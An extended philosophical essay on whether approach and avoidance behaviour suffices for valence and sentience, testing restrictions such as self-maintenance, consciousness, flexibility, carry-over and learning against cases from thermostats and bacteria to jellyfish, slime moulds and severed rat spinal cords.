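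Requiring self-maintenance does well on the two questions for a restriction. It excludes ordinary thermostats and Braitenberg's vehicles, includes every animal, and gives a reason for including bacteria. But it has trouble with larger systems. Thompson points out that immune systems and insect colonies also seem to maintain themselves in the required sense, though we do not think of them as sentient individuals. If we are right about them, sentience requires more than maintaining oneself and responding to value.

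What is good for an organism can also differ from what its valenced states respond to. People enjoy saccharin, which has almost no food value, and can breathe a fatal amount of carbon monoxide without finding it unpleasant. An enactivist can reply that only conditions the organism registers as good or bad count. But this reply needs an account of registering, which brings back the question of which internal states are positive or negative. Survival may explain why it matters to the organism whether a state is positive or negative without explaining what makes the state one or the other.

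Thompson mainly doubts the third step. It seems conceivable that an organism could respond to what threatens or sustains it without feeling anything, so the step is not true by definition. It is also not the best explanation of the evidence if one can explain the organism's behaviour without feeling. He concludes that responding to value does not establish that an organism has pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

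Thompson does not conclude from this that only animals are sentient. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka observe that people and other animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate their movements unconsciously, and doubt that these abilities require feeling in bacteria. Thompson replies that unconscious processes in a conscious animal may depend on the rest of that animal. A person's unconscious adjustment of posture is weak evidence about a bacterium, whose whole way of living is different. He also considers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who rejects sentience in bacteria partly because their behaviour does not seem to involve feeling. Thompson finds it easy to see feeling in the same behaviour. Neither impression is strong evidence, which is a good reason not to base a criterion of valence on how lifelike something looks.

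Thompson allows that researchers may assume that responding to value involves feeling, and see whether the assumption leads to new models and experiments. If it does, that would count in the assumption's favour. Until then, the enactive argument supports at most functional valence in bacteria.

### Machines that maintain themselves

The first step of the enactive argument applies to self-maintaining systems in general and does not mention cells. Thompson deliberately leaves artificial sentience aside, but a defender who excludes thermostats because their survival is not at stake has to say whether a machine built so that its survival was at stake would be valenced.

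A starving bacterium eventually falls apart because it has to keep replacing its own components. According to *Grounding cognition*, the system that steers the cell in chemotaxis helps to provide the energy and conditions for building both the flagella and the steering system itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does not maintain itself in this way. If its battery goes flat, it can sit in a cupboard for a month and work again once someone charges it.

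Kingson Man and Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials and make them regulate their own condition, as a route to machines with something like feelings. Vulnerability would give such a robot a reason to avoid sharp edges and high temperatures. But vulnerability is easy to add to almost anything. Suppose someone puts a thermostat in a wax case that melts at 30 °C, destroying the switch. The thermostat now helps preserve itself by turning off the heating at 20.5 °C, but it is hardly any more plausible that it has valence.

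An enactivist can answer that the thermostat did not make the wax and cannot repair it. This answer works, but it means self-production matters more than danger. A robot that gathered materials, rebuilt its own skin and motors, and stopped existing if it failed to do so would apparently meet the conditions. Excluding it just because it was not made of cells would invite the charge of chauvinism.

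It is also unclear why producing one's own parts should matter to valence. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine to clean her blood, but her pain is no less painful for that. The enactivist may reply that her cells still maintain themselves, but so do the cells of someone under general anaesthetic, who feels nothing. So self-production is not sufficient for feeling, though it may be necessary.

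### Leaving the exclusion to consciousness

A defender can avoid these difficulties by applying the criterion only to functional valence. Bacteria and perhaps thermostats would then meet only one of the two requirements for sentience, and the liberality objection would be much weaker.

Carruthers gives evidence that valence can occur without consciousness. People can learn to like or dislike something through stimuli they do not consciously notice. Valence also helps determine what becomes conscious. His example is someone proofreading a dull article who reads the word "island". The word unconsciously activates memories of a Caribbean holiday, the positive valence of those memories attracts attention, and the person then starts thinking about tropical fish. If this description is right, the memories had valence before they were conscious.

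Researchers on animal emotion often make the same separation. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, for example, uses "affect" for positive or negative states that influence motivation, learning and action, whether or not the animal feels them. But Carruthers's evidence comes from people, who are conscious most of the time, so it shows only that a particular valenced state can be unconscious. It leaves open whether a creature with no conscious states could have valence, although his account of valence as a representation of value gives no obvious reason why it could not.

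Carruthers's account also sets a higher standard for functional valence than the criterion does. In his view, appraising a bear as dangerous causes both the urge to run and the negative valence of fear, and the urge does not depend on the valence. An animal could therefore have an urge to flee without any valenced state causing it. So approach and avoidance are not enough even for unconscious valence, and a defender of the criterion cannot simply adopt his theory.

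Barlassina and the philosopher Max Khan Hayward connect valence with consciousness much more closely. According to their theory, reflexive imperativism, a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant experience has the content "Less of me!". Barlassina gives the example of someone whose mouth burns after eating a hot pepper. They know the pepper has not damaged their mouth, but they still run for a glass of milk because they want to get rid of the sensation. The experience of seeing a pen on a desk normally contains no such command, so it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

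These commands must refer to an experience, so a bacterium that has no experiences has no valence on this theory, however reliably it swims toward aspartate. Mikhalevich describes a similar view held by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who treats valence as a command within conscious experience. On these accounts, a defender cannot grant bacteria valence while denying that they are conscious, because valence requires consciousness.

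Barlassina also describes rats that apparently enjoy something they avoid. After damage to a part of the brain called the central nucleus of the amygdala, they make facial expressions of pleasure when they taste salt, but reject solutions containing more than 0.2% of it. This does not refute the criterion, which says only that approach and avoidance are sufficient for valence. Hunger is a more direct problem. Barlassina holds that hunger always motivates a person to get food but is sometimes neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If so, a person can approach food because of a state that has no valence. A defender might reply that such hunger is mildly unpleasant without the person noticing, and Barlassina does not cite an experiment that would rule this out.

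Reflexive imperativism excludes simple systems mainly because it requires experience. Without that requirement, a negative state might just be one that tends to bring about its own end. The thermostat's metal strip meets this description when the room is cold, because the heating it switches on bends it back. In *E. coli*, the chemical resetting of the receptors ends the cell's responses to both improvement and deterioration, so both would count as negative.

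The theory might also seem to exclude too many animals. A state that commands "less of me" refers to an experience, and many researchers doubt that nonhuman animals can represent their own mental states. Carruthers rejects the theory but defends it against this objection, on the grounds that a state could refer to itself as the word "this" refers to whatever someone points at, which would not require a concept of experience. He finds it harder to reconcile the theory with the fact that people stare at a gruesome accident. If the unpleasant sight commanded less of itself, people should tend to look away, but a bad event attracts attention because it is worth knowing about.

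### Small networks and theories of consciousness

Whichever account of valence is right, relying on consciousness to exclude simple systems works only if a theory of consciousness excludes them. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner raised a problem for many theories of consciousness, known as the small-network argument. The method is to find the smallest network that meets a theory's conditions for consciousness. If a handful of connected units is enough, then either that network is conscious or the theory has left something out.

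A network of just three units can seem to meet the conditions that some theories set for consciousness. Some theories associate consciousness with recurrent processing, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Two units that excite each other form such a loop. Other theories require a system to represent its own states. If a third unit switches on whenever the first is active, the network has at least a crude indicator of its own activity. Supporters of these theories will reply that the three units don't do what the theories really require, and they may well be right. But they then have to say what is missing, as a functionalist does when faced with Block's pain machine.

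Integrated information theory measures how far the parts of a system act together as a whole. Thompson notes that it implies that even some inorganic systems are conscious, and he adds that this is unlikely to appeal to people who do not already believe that consciousness is extremely widespread. Adding such a theory to the approach–avoidance criterion could therefore bring back the objection that the separate condition was meant to answer.

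Requiring both functional valence and consciousness is still stricter than requiring either alone. A network with a feedback loop but no tendency to approach or avoid anything would fail, and so would a thermostat without the loop. The valenced state must also be the conscious one, so adding a conscious network to a thermostat is not enough if the two don't interact. But an engineer could send the temperature signal through the loop on its way to the heating switch. Under a permissive enough theory of consciousness, the resulting device would meet both requirements with only a few extra parts.

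A stricter theory could avoid this, but it is hard to know how strict it should be. Thompson describes a circle in which researchers need a theory of consciousness they have good reason to trust to find out which creatures are sentient, but need to know which simple creatures are sentient to test the theory on them. A theory that requires a large brain would exclude the three-unit network, but it might also exclude an insect that feels pain.

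Someone who uses the separate condition can reasonably say that these are problems for every account of sentience, not for the criterion in particular. That defence is strongest if functional valence is only the first of two requirements and nobody expects it to reveal much by itself. But this defence makes the criterion less useful for studying animals. If a thermostat has functional valence in the same sense as a shrimp, a biologist who finds it in the shrimp learns only that the shrimp moves toward some things and away from others, which they had already observed.

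## Requiring flexible behaviour

The criterion has to require more than approach and avoidance if biologists are to learn anything new about a shrimp by applying it. One natural addition is flexibility. A thermostat does the same thing every time the room cools to 19.5 °C, which may be part of why nobody thinks it finds the cold unpleasant.

The argument for this restriction builds on the point in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* that automatic choices show no affect. When a stimulus triggers a movement directly, the stimulus and the wiring explain the movement, and a state of finding the stimulus bad would add nothing to the explanation. When the same stimulus can lead to different movements, something inside the system must determine which one occurs, and valence is one candidate.

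The paper applies this reasoning to diet. Octopuses at one site in Bonaire ate a wide range of prey as a population, but some individuals specialised, including one that ate one young conch snail after another. A species that ate only one thing might be responding automatically to a few stimuli, and one that ate everything might be eating whatever it found. The combination of a varied diet across the population and specialised diets in some individuals suggests individual preferences.

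However, "flexibility" can mean at least three things:

- State-dependence: the response to a stimulus varies with the system's internal state.
- Multiple means: the system has several ways of reaching the same end.
- Carry-over: the response outlasts its stimulus and affects what the system does in new situations.

A system can have one of these without the others, and they differ greatly in what they exclude.

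### State-dependence

Animals pass this test easily. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) describes how hunger makes fruit flies more sensitive to sugar, because certain neurons release more dopamine onto the cells that taste it.

But a thermostat with a night setting also meets this requirement. Suppose it aims for 20 °C by day and 16 °C at night. In a room at 18 °C, it turns the heating on at noon and off at midnight, so it responds differently to the same stimulus. One could likewise fit Braitenberg's vehicle 2a with a relay that crosses its wires when the battery runs low. It would then avoid lights when the battery is full and speed towards them when it is low.

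*E. coli* also meets the flexibility requirement, and can even reverse its preferences. Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, studied how the bacterium responds to heat. They raised the temperature in 3 °C steps while monitoring the activity of CheA, the enzyme that makes tumbles more likely. They also counted cells across a narrow channel that was warmer on one side. Cells in a plain solution always preferred warmth, though less strongly above 30 °C. Cells that had adapted to high levels of two attractants, serine and a relative of aspartate, preferred cold across the whole range tested. With only one of the attractants, cells moved toward warmth when cool and away from it when hot, so they could gather at a temperature in between.

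The explanation appears to be that methyl groups build up on a receptor as the cell adapts to an attractant and change how the receptor responds to warming. Changing the proportions of the two main receptors, Tar and Tsr, can also shift the temperature at which the preference reverses or eliminate the reversal. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* reports similarly opposed responses to the hormone norepinephrine, which attracts cells with only Tar and repels cells with only Tsr.

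A defender might require the internal state to reflect a need, as hunger does, unlike a clock. This would not clearly exclude *E. coli*, because when serine is present the cells gather at roughly the temperature where they grow best. It also would not exclude a thermostat that lowered its own setting when the oil tank ran low, unless "need" were defined so that only self-maintaining systems could have one. In that case, the self-maintenance requirement would exclude the thermostat even without the flexibility requirement.

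### Several means to one end

A system that reaches the same end from different starting points, like the marble in a bowl, may have only one way of getting there. In the thesis *Valuation*, Krude (2025) describes a thin tube that lets water out of a small tank whenever the soil around a plant is dry. The tube brings the soil to about the same moisture after a cool day or a hot one, but all it ever does is release water. To exclude such devices, the restriction has to require different actions, not just different starting points.

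Understood this way, the flexibility requirement excludes ordinary thermostats and Braitenberg's simple vehicles. It arguably excludes *E. coli* too, at least in chemotaxis, because runs and tumbles are two parts of one method. But *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled pond organism, is harder to exclude.

In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that *S. roeseli* responds to repeated irritation with a series of different behaviours. It bends away, changes the beating of the cilia (tiny hairs) around its mouth, contracts onto its anchor, and finally detaches and swims off. Biologists came to doubt this after a replication failed in 1967, but that experiment used a different species, which tends to swim rather than stay anchored.

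In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the work with the right species. Jennings had used carmine, a red powder, but it rarely provoked a response, so they switched to plastic beads in a solution of the poison sodium azide. They released pulses of beads near each cell through a fine glass needle, usually waiting until the cell seemed settled before the next pulse. Their data come from 57 video recordings.

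Few cells went through the whole series, and the order varied. The main results were:

- All 44 cells that detached had contracted first.
- Of these 44 cells, 30 had also bent or changed their cilia at some point before detaching.
- Of the 44 cells that both contracted and either bent or changed their cilia, 40 contracted later.

Only the last result is good evidence that the behaviours came in a particular order. Detaching ended the series, so anything else a cell did had to come before it, and the first two results show only how common the other behaviours were. If bending or ciliary change were equally likely to come before or after contraction, we would expect about 22 of the 44 cells to contract later. The observed number was 40, far more than chance would normally produce.

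Dexter and colleagues describe the cell as changing its mind about how to respond, and they distinguish this from habituation and conditioning. But a simpler mechanism could produce the same sequence of responses. If a little azide makes a cell bend and more makes it contract, the cell would move from one response to the next as azide built up over several pulses, without registering that the earlier response had failed. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length or the accumulated azide.

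Their analysis of the last step also counts against the idea that a cell detaches because contraction keeps failing. Among the cells that detached, the share still attached after *k* contractions was close to:

share still attached = (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* ≈ 0.5

About half the cells would remain attached after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, as expected if each cell had an even chance of detaching after every contraction. If repeated failure made a cell switch from contracting to detaching, the chance of detaching should rise with each failure, but it seems to stay the same. The calculation leaves out cells that never detached during filming, including one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse, so the true chance of detaching may be lower than a half.

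The purpose of the behaviour is also unclear. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, points out that *S. roeseli* meets neither carmine nor beads in azide in its natural habitat, so these experiments do not show what normally triggers the series. A reasonable guess is that the behaviour serves to escape something harmful.

Still, *Stentor* does have several ways of avoiding a stimulus, and other cells are flexible too. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming* notes that single-celled organisms often try something different when one behaviour has failed, and studies how *Paramecium* tries to back out of a narrow tube closed at one end. Engineers could also easily give a heating system several ways of warming a room. It might turn on the radiators, start a fan heater if the room was still cold after ten minutes, and close the shutters if that failed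 too.

A stricter requirement would count only means that nobody had built in. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes octopuses that try to catch hermit crabs carrying stinging anemones on their shells. After being stung, an octopus may approach from another angle or try to blow the anemone off with a jet of water. This looks more inventive than the heating system's fixed list, but it is hard to say how inventive an animal must be. An animal with only a few ways of escaping injury could still feel pain.

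### States that outlast their cause

Anderson and Adolphs wanted a way to recognise emotions in animals that have little in common with people, such as flies and worms. They even ask how one would recognise emotions in Martians. They define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that particular stimuli trigger and that causes behaviour along with changes in the body and in thinking. The animal may or may not feel it. They list four features:

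- Scalability: the state comes in degrees, and a stronger one may bring a different behaviour, as when an animal stops freezing and flees because a predator has come closer.
- Valence: opposite states tend to produce opposite behaviours.
- Persistence: the state can outlast the stimulus.
- Generalisation: many different stimuli can cause the state, it has many effects, and it influences responses to unrelated things.

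Scalability and valence add little here, because the strong form of the criterion already requires a state with a sign and a degree, and because Anderson and Adolphs's simplest example of opposite behaviours is approach and withdrawal. Persistence and generalisation, which together make up carry-over, do more to distinguish these states from reflexes.

Small animals seem to show carry-over. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell unrelated to the shaking. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* reports that the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* keeps fleeing after a shock ends and ignores food while fleeing. Worms that speed up because of high oxygen still stay near their food, so speed alone does not explain why the shocked worms ignore it.

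*E. coli* partly meets this requirement. Many chemicals affect CheA, as do temperature and acidity, so many different causes produce the same state. But that state mainly affects the motors, and the response to a brief pulse of attractant soon ends. The attractant was still present in the experiments where the preference for heat reversed, so the reversal may not be carry-over from one kind of stimulus to another. Dexter and colleagues did not test whether contact with the beads changed how a *Stentor* cell responded to anything else.

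Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, uses similar features to distinguish states within a single animal. In crayfish and squid, a few neurons can trigger a rapid escape. The response is all-or-nothing, brief and closely tied to its trigger, so he does not count the circuit as producing an emotion. Hunting in larval zebrafish is coordinated and persistent, but he does not count it either, because particular patterns of prey movement trigger it too rigidly. These judgements leave open whether a crayfish has other states that qualify as emotions.

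Carry-over therefore excludes every simple system that the objection began with, but one of them can meet the requirement with a small addition. Suppose vehicle 2a has a variable called "alarm", which rises by 1 whenever the vehicle hits something, overheats or detects a loud noise, and otherwise loses a tenth of its value each second. The higher the alarm, the faster the wheels turn and the more sharply the vehicle steers away from light. After one collision the alarm is 1, and it falls to 0.48 after seven seconds and 0.12 after twenty. The alarm comes in degrees, has several causes and effects, and temporarily makes the vehicle avoid light more strongly, even though light had nothing to do with the collision.

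Anderson and Adolphs could exclude this vehicle because it has no central nervous system. The same requirement would exclude *Stentor* and every other single-celled organism, whatever they turned out to do. The review *Animal emotion* calls the definition very broad, which is fair for animals, but it would also exclude a Martian in which different parts did the work of a central nervous system. Adolphs himself describes the features as ones that someone would engineer into an artificial system to control behaviour less rigidly than a reflex and faster than deliberate action. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* notes that some artificial networks already use signals that spread widely through them, but denies that such signals are enough to establish feeling.

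### Rigid responses that may accompany pain

Requiring any kind of flexibility could exclude too much if researchers looked for it in the response itself. A cook who touches a hot pan pulls back their hand in much the same way each time, and it still hurts. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that a withdrawal reflex does not establish pain. The reflex does not count against pain either. Vets rely on fairly stereotyped signs, such as facial expressions, to judge whether an animal is in pain. The evidence for these methods is often weak, but not because the signs are too rigid. In one review that the paper cites, 13 of 20 pain-assessment tools had low or very low support.

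Fear raises the same problem. Adolphs concentrates on emotional behaviours such as fighting and fleeing because they are direct, fairly automatic and stereotyped. A mouse that freezes when it sees a predator shows almost no behaviour, let alone several means to one end. The requirement should therefore apply to the state behind the behaviour. An octopus with a crushed arm inks and jets away, as octopuses normally do when hurt, but it also becomes more sensitive to touch around the injury and elsewhere. Injured squid flee sooner from an approaching fish, and an anaesthetic removes this extra wariness.

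Even then, a test designed for emotions may fit pain badly. Adolphs does not count pain as an emotion, partly because it is not about something in the environment and partly because it is not differentiated enough. This is a choice about how to use the word "emotion", and he does not deny that pain is unpleasant. But pain is one of the clearest examples of valence, so a restriction on valence should not exclude it. Requiring every valenced state to persist is a particular problem, because a sharp pain that vanished at once would not count. *Examining affective structure in chickens* suggests that some punishing stimuli may have a powerful but brief effect, while others have a mild and lasting one.

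A better requirement would apply to what the system can do and not to each of its states. It might say that a system has functional valence only if it can enter a state that:

- several different stimuli can cause
- can last after they end
- makes the system more inclined to approach, or more inclined to avoid, a range of things unrelated to the cause

A brief pain could then count if a more severe injury of the same kind would produce such a state. The condition about approach and avoidance is included because a state can persist and generalise without being positive or negative. A laptop that overheats or runs low on power may dim its screen, slow its processor and stop checking for messages, but none of this makes it seek or avoid anything.

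This version mentions no species, cells or nervous systems. It excludes thermostats, Braitenberg's simple vehicles and, on present evidence, *E. coli*, and it may well include bees and squid. Requiring state-dependence excludes almost nothing, and requiring multiple means still admits a three-stage heating system, so carry-over is the only kind of flexibility that makes the requirement much stricter. Carry-over works better as evidence than as a definition, because the vehicle with an alarm meets the requirement with one extra variable. Biologists could test whether *Stentor* meets it by exposing a cell to the beads, rinsing them away, and checking whether it then contracts more readily at a light touch.

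## Requiring learning

If *Stentor* cells contracted more readily after the beads were rinsed away, psychologists would call the change sensitisation and count it as a simple kind of learning. Those who treat learning as the mark of valence usually mean a more demanding kind, in which a good or bad outcome changes what an animal does later.

If one rat gets food when it presses a lever and another gets a shock, the first will press more often and the second less often. Something followed the press in both cases, so that fact alone can't explain why the rats changed in opposite directions. Each rat must register the outcome in a way that determines both the direction and the size of the change. A state that does this has a sign and a degree, and it performs much of the function of valence. In *E. coli*, by contrast, natural selection determined which chemicals to approach and which to avoid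 before any particular cell existed.

### Carruthers on evaluative learning

Carruthers describes the process in more detail. When someone is about to eat an apple, their brain retrieves a stored value for apples and forms an expectation of how pleasant this one will be. If the apple turns out better than expected, an error signal raises the stored value, and if it turns out worse, the value falls. The simplest mathematical version is:

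new value = old value + learning rate × (experienced value − old value)

With a stored value of 4, an apple worth 6 and a learning rate of 0.25, the new value is 4.5. A second apple worth 6 raises it only to about 4.9, because the expectation is now closer to the apple's worth.

Some things count as good or bad without any learning. Carruthers calls these primary reinforcers and punishers, and natural selection has fixed their value. For example, food is good to a hungry animal, and tissue damage is bad. Other things acquire value through learning, because they predict the primary ones. Someone who eats a chicken salad and then spends the night vomiting, for instance, may find chicken disgusting for weeks.

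Carruthers reports that researchers take valence to be common to every organism capable of evaluative learning, and adds that this covers "almost all living creatures". His examples are insects, snails and other invertebrates, so this goes well beyond them if "creatures" includes microbes. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, note that some researchers credit bacteria with learning to predict changes in their surroundings. But in most of those experiments, the bacteria evolved the response over many generations, and no single cell learned it. Carruthers could more easily defend "almost all animals".

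His claim implies that whatever learns in this way has valence, but it leaves open whether something that can't learn might have valence too. Anyone who makes learning a requirement also needs the claim that things that can't learn lack valence.

How much the requirement excludes depends on the kind of learning. In rough order of difficulty, the candidates are:

- Habituation: the response to a repeated stimulus weakens, and recovers after a rest.
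- Classical conditioning: a neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it predicts something attractive or aversive.
- Instrumental learning: an action becomes more or less common because of what follows it.
- Unlimited associative learning: an animal can learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, build on what it has learned, and revise it.

### Habituation in slime moulds

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow, crawling cell with many nuclei and no neurons. Once a day, Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a 13-millimetre bridge of jelly to reach food. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Slime moulds avoid both chemicals, though neither seems to harm them at these doses.

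On the first day, the slime moulds with a plain bridge took about an hour to move onto it and another hour to cross. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, in a thin strand that touched little of the surface. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours. Over five days both groups grew less hesitant, and the quinine group came to cross twice as fast. They had not just become tired or insensitive, because slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine. After two days without either chemical, the quinine group was as reluctant as at the start, and the caffeine group had regained some of its reluctance.

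This meets the usual tests for habituation, but habituation is poor evidence of valence, because the response can fade without anything good or bad following the quinine. The cell only has to respond less to a repeated stimulus. *E. coli* does this too, over seconds instead of days, when methyl groups reset its receptors. Boisseau and colleagues suspect that the change takes place at the slime mould's sensors and not in any central process.

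The memory may partly consist of the chemical itself. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, which repeated the quinine result, cites experiments in which habituation depended on slime moulds absorbing and retaining the chemical. Fused slime moulds share their contents, which may include the chemical. This could help explain why, as Quanta Magazine (2018) reports from Dussutour's laboratory, a slime mould with no experience of the repellent can acquire the habituation by fusing with one that has it.

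### Conditioning in single cells

Classical conditioning is a better candidate, because the second stimulus has to matter to the learner. Researchers have disagreed for over a century about whether any single cell can learn this way. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the work of Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who studied *Paramecium* in the 1950s.

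Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of paramecia, which eat bacteria, for 15 seconds at a time. On every third trial, she first coated the wire with bacteria. After this training, more paramecia clung to a clean wire than before. Paramecia exposed only to clean wires showed no such increase, nor did untrained ones. She later reported that the effect could last up to 12 hours and that it disappeared if she tested the cells in the dark.

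Donald Jensen argued that Gelber's training had changed the dish rather than the cells, because the coated wire left bacteria behind and paramecia would gather where the food was. Gelber answered that she stirred the fluid between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then reproduced her result, but it vanished when they stirred the dish vigorously just before the test.

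Gershman and colleagues interpret the stirring differently. Animals stop responding to a signal if food becomes just as common without it, and stirring spreads bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts them. They conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning. I think this is too generous, because one stir gives the cells very little time to unlearn anything but would disperse leftover food at once. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* is more cautious, noting that many studies of learning in such cells lack proper controls. Moving trained paramecia into fresh fluid before the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

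Other experiments avoid the problem of leftover food. Gershman and colleagues describe one from 1979 in which paramecia learned to avoid a vibration that signalled an aversive stimulus. They did not learn this when the vibration and the stimulus came at random, as expected if the cells had learned to associate the two. But similar experiments gave inconsistent results. In other experiments, paramecia escaped from a narrow tube faster with practice, apparently by learning to swim down. *Stentor* cells in such a tube also swam down more often over time, even when the only way out was at the top.

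*Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar claim for a different kind of cell. Ruling out conditioning in single cells would be rash. If it does occur, requiring classical conditioning for valence will admit some single cells while still excluding ordinary thermostats.

### Jellyfish and sea anemones

Until recently, the same doubts applied to cnidarians, such as jellyfish and sea anemones, which have neurons but no central brain. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* sums up the older view. It identifies only one report of associative learning in a cnidarian, in which a sea anemone contracted its tentacles in response to a light that predicted a shock. Later experiments had failed to reproduce the result.

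Two studies in 2023 changed the evidence. In one, Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested *Tripedalia cystophora*, a box jellyfish about a centimetre across that hunts among mangrove roots and judges its distance from the roots by how dark they look against the water. They put jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall. The stripes looked like distant roots, so at first the animals kept bumping into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were staying about 50% further from it and hitting it half as often.

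The same team removed some of the jellyfish's eye-bearing structures, which have only about a thousand neurons each. At first, an isolated structure did not respond to faint bars. After the team paired the bars with weak electrical pulses, which stood in for collisions, the structure began to send the signals that would make a jellyfish turn away.

The other study, by Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Pedro Martinez and Simon Sprecher, again tested anemones with light and shock. Anemones that had received the two together later contracted in response to the light more often than those that had received them separately.

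The jellyfish result also suggests that some earlier failures to find learning may be due to the choice of task. Sims argues that experimenters who study organisms without neurons tend to choose stimuli that work with animals and neglect how the organism lives. Jellyfish have neurons, but his point would apply to them too. Bielecki and Garm's team succeeded with a task modelled on a problem that the jellyfish faces all day.

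### Legs that learn without a brain

Instrumental learning seems closer still to valence, because the outcome changes the action that led to it. But something very like it can occur in rats' legs without the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords so that no signals could pass between the brain and the hind legs.

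Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. Whenever one of the first rat's legs hung down, a contact on the paw touched salt water and completed a circuit that shocked a muscle in the leg. The shock bent the leg, which lifted the contact out of the water and ended the shock. A second rat, wired to the first, got the same shocks at the same time, whatever its own leg was doing.

Earlier researchers found that the first rat's leg spent less time in the water than the second's, and inferred that the spinal cord had learned. Critics showed that a purely mechanical leg would give the same result. The first rat's leg gets a shock the moment it drops, so it always rises again immediately. The second rat's leg gets a shock only when the first rat's leg drops, so it can stay in the water until then.

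Grau's group therefore measured how long the leg stayed up each time. For every minute of training, they calculated:

average time up = (60 seconds − time in the water) ÷ (number of bends + 1)

A leg that touched the water 29 times in a minute, for 0.08 seconds each, would stay up for about 1.9 seconds at a time. With only four such touches, it would stay up for about 12 seconds at a time. A mechanical leg that falls back at the same speed each time should show no increase in how long it stays up. This time rose steadily over 30 minutes in the rats that controlled their shocks, but not in the rats without control.

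When the researchers later gave every rat control over the shocks, the rats that had controlled them before learned faster than untrained rats. Those that had received uncontrollable shocks failed to learn, although they bent their legs most often. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock (about 180 shocks of 0.08 seconds each, or 14 seconds of current in total) could block learning for up to 48 hours.

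Delaying the start of each shock by a tenth of a second stopped the cord from learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. This means the leg was not learning to escape the shock. Grau and colleagues suggest that the leg's position acts like Pavlov's bell, with signals from the leg triggering an early bend as it sinks toward the angle at which the last shock came.

Classical conditioning works in the severed spinal cord too. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, describe experiments in which a weak stimulus to one leg nerve came just before a strong stimulus to another. The weak stimulus then made the leg bend more strongly. Reversing the order prevented the learning, and repeating the weak stimulus alone made the learned response fade.

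Hardly anyone believes that a length of spinal cord suffers. Grau and colleagues state that the rats feel no pain from the shocks, since the fibres that would carry the signals to the brain are cut. This shows only that the signals don't reach the brain, and a panpsychist could still ask whether the cord itself suffers. But if it doesn't, learning from one's own actions is not sufficient for felt valence.

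It is less clear that the cord lacks functional valence. The start of a shock determines which way the leg's behaviour changes, as the argument from learning requires. There is also some carry-over, since uncontrollable shock to the tail stops the leg from learning later, and uncontrollable shock makes the hind paws more reactive to touch. Being only part of an animal does not by itself rule out valence in the cord, because the brain is only a part too. A box jellyfish's detached eye structure would raise the same question.

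A better reply is that the shock changes one reflex but leaves no stored value. Grau and colleagues would not call this operant learning, in which an experimenter can train almost any action with various rewards. They cannot choose whether the same shock trains a leg to bend or to straighten, and they cannot train bending with a variety of outcomes. Carruthers's apple eater, by contrast, stores a value for apples, which could affect what they buy, cook or refuse.

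Psychologists can test for such a value by training a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, then making it ill after it eats the pellets somewhere else. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, before tasting another pellet there, it must have combined two things it learned separately. Strengthening or weakening a reflex would not produce this result.

### Unlimited associative learning

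Ginsburg and Jablonka build a much higher standard around abilities of this sort. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of the point in evolution at which animals became conscious. In a later paper with Birch, they list what an animal must be able to do:

- learn about a combination of features, such as a red circle, as distinct from anything red or anything round
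- learn about stimuli or actions that are new to it and don't already trigger a reflex
- use one learned signal to learn another, as when a tone predicts a light that predicts food
- connect a signal with an outcome that comes after the signal has ended, which psychologists call trace conditioning
- change the value of a stimulus or action when circumstances change

*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes an experiment in which cuttlefish showed something close to the last ability. When their favourite food reliably arrived in the evening, they learned to refuse a less favoured food during the day. When the evening deliveries were random, they ate whatever was available during the day.

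This standard is good at excluding simple systems. The severed spinal cord fails it, since it learns only by adjusting a reflex it already has. Slime moulds and paramecia have shown nothing close to the learning it requires, and the box jellyfish has so far shown only a small part of it. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods such as octopuses meet the standard. It would leave unclear whether many of the invertebrates to which Carruthers attributes valence have it.

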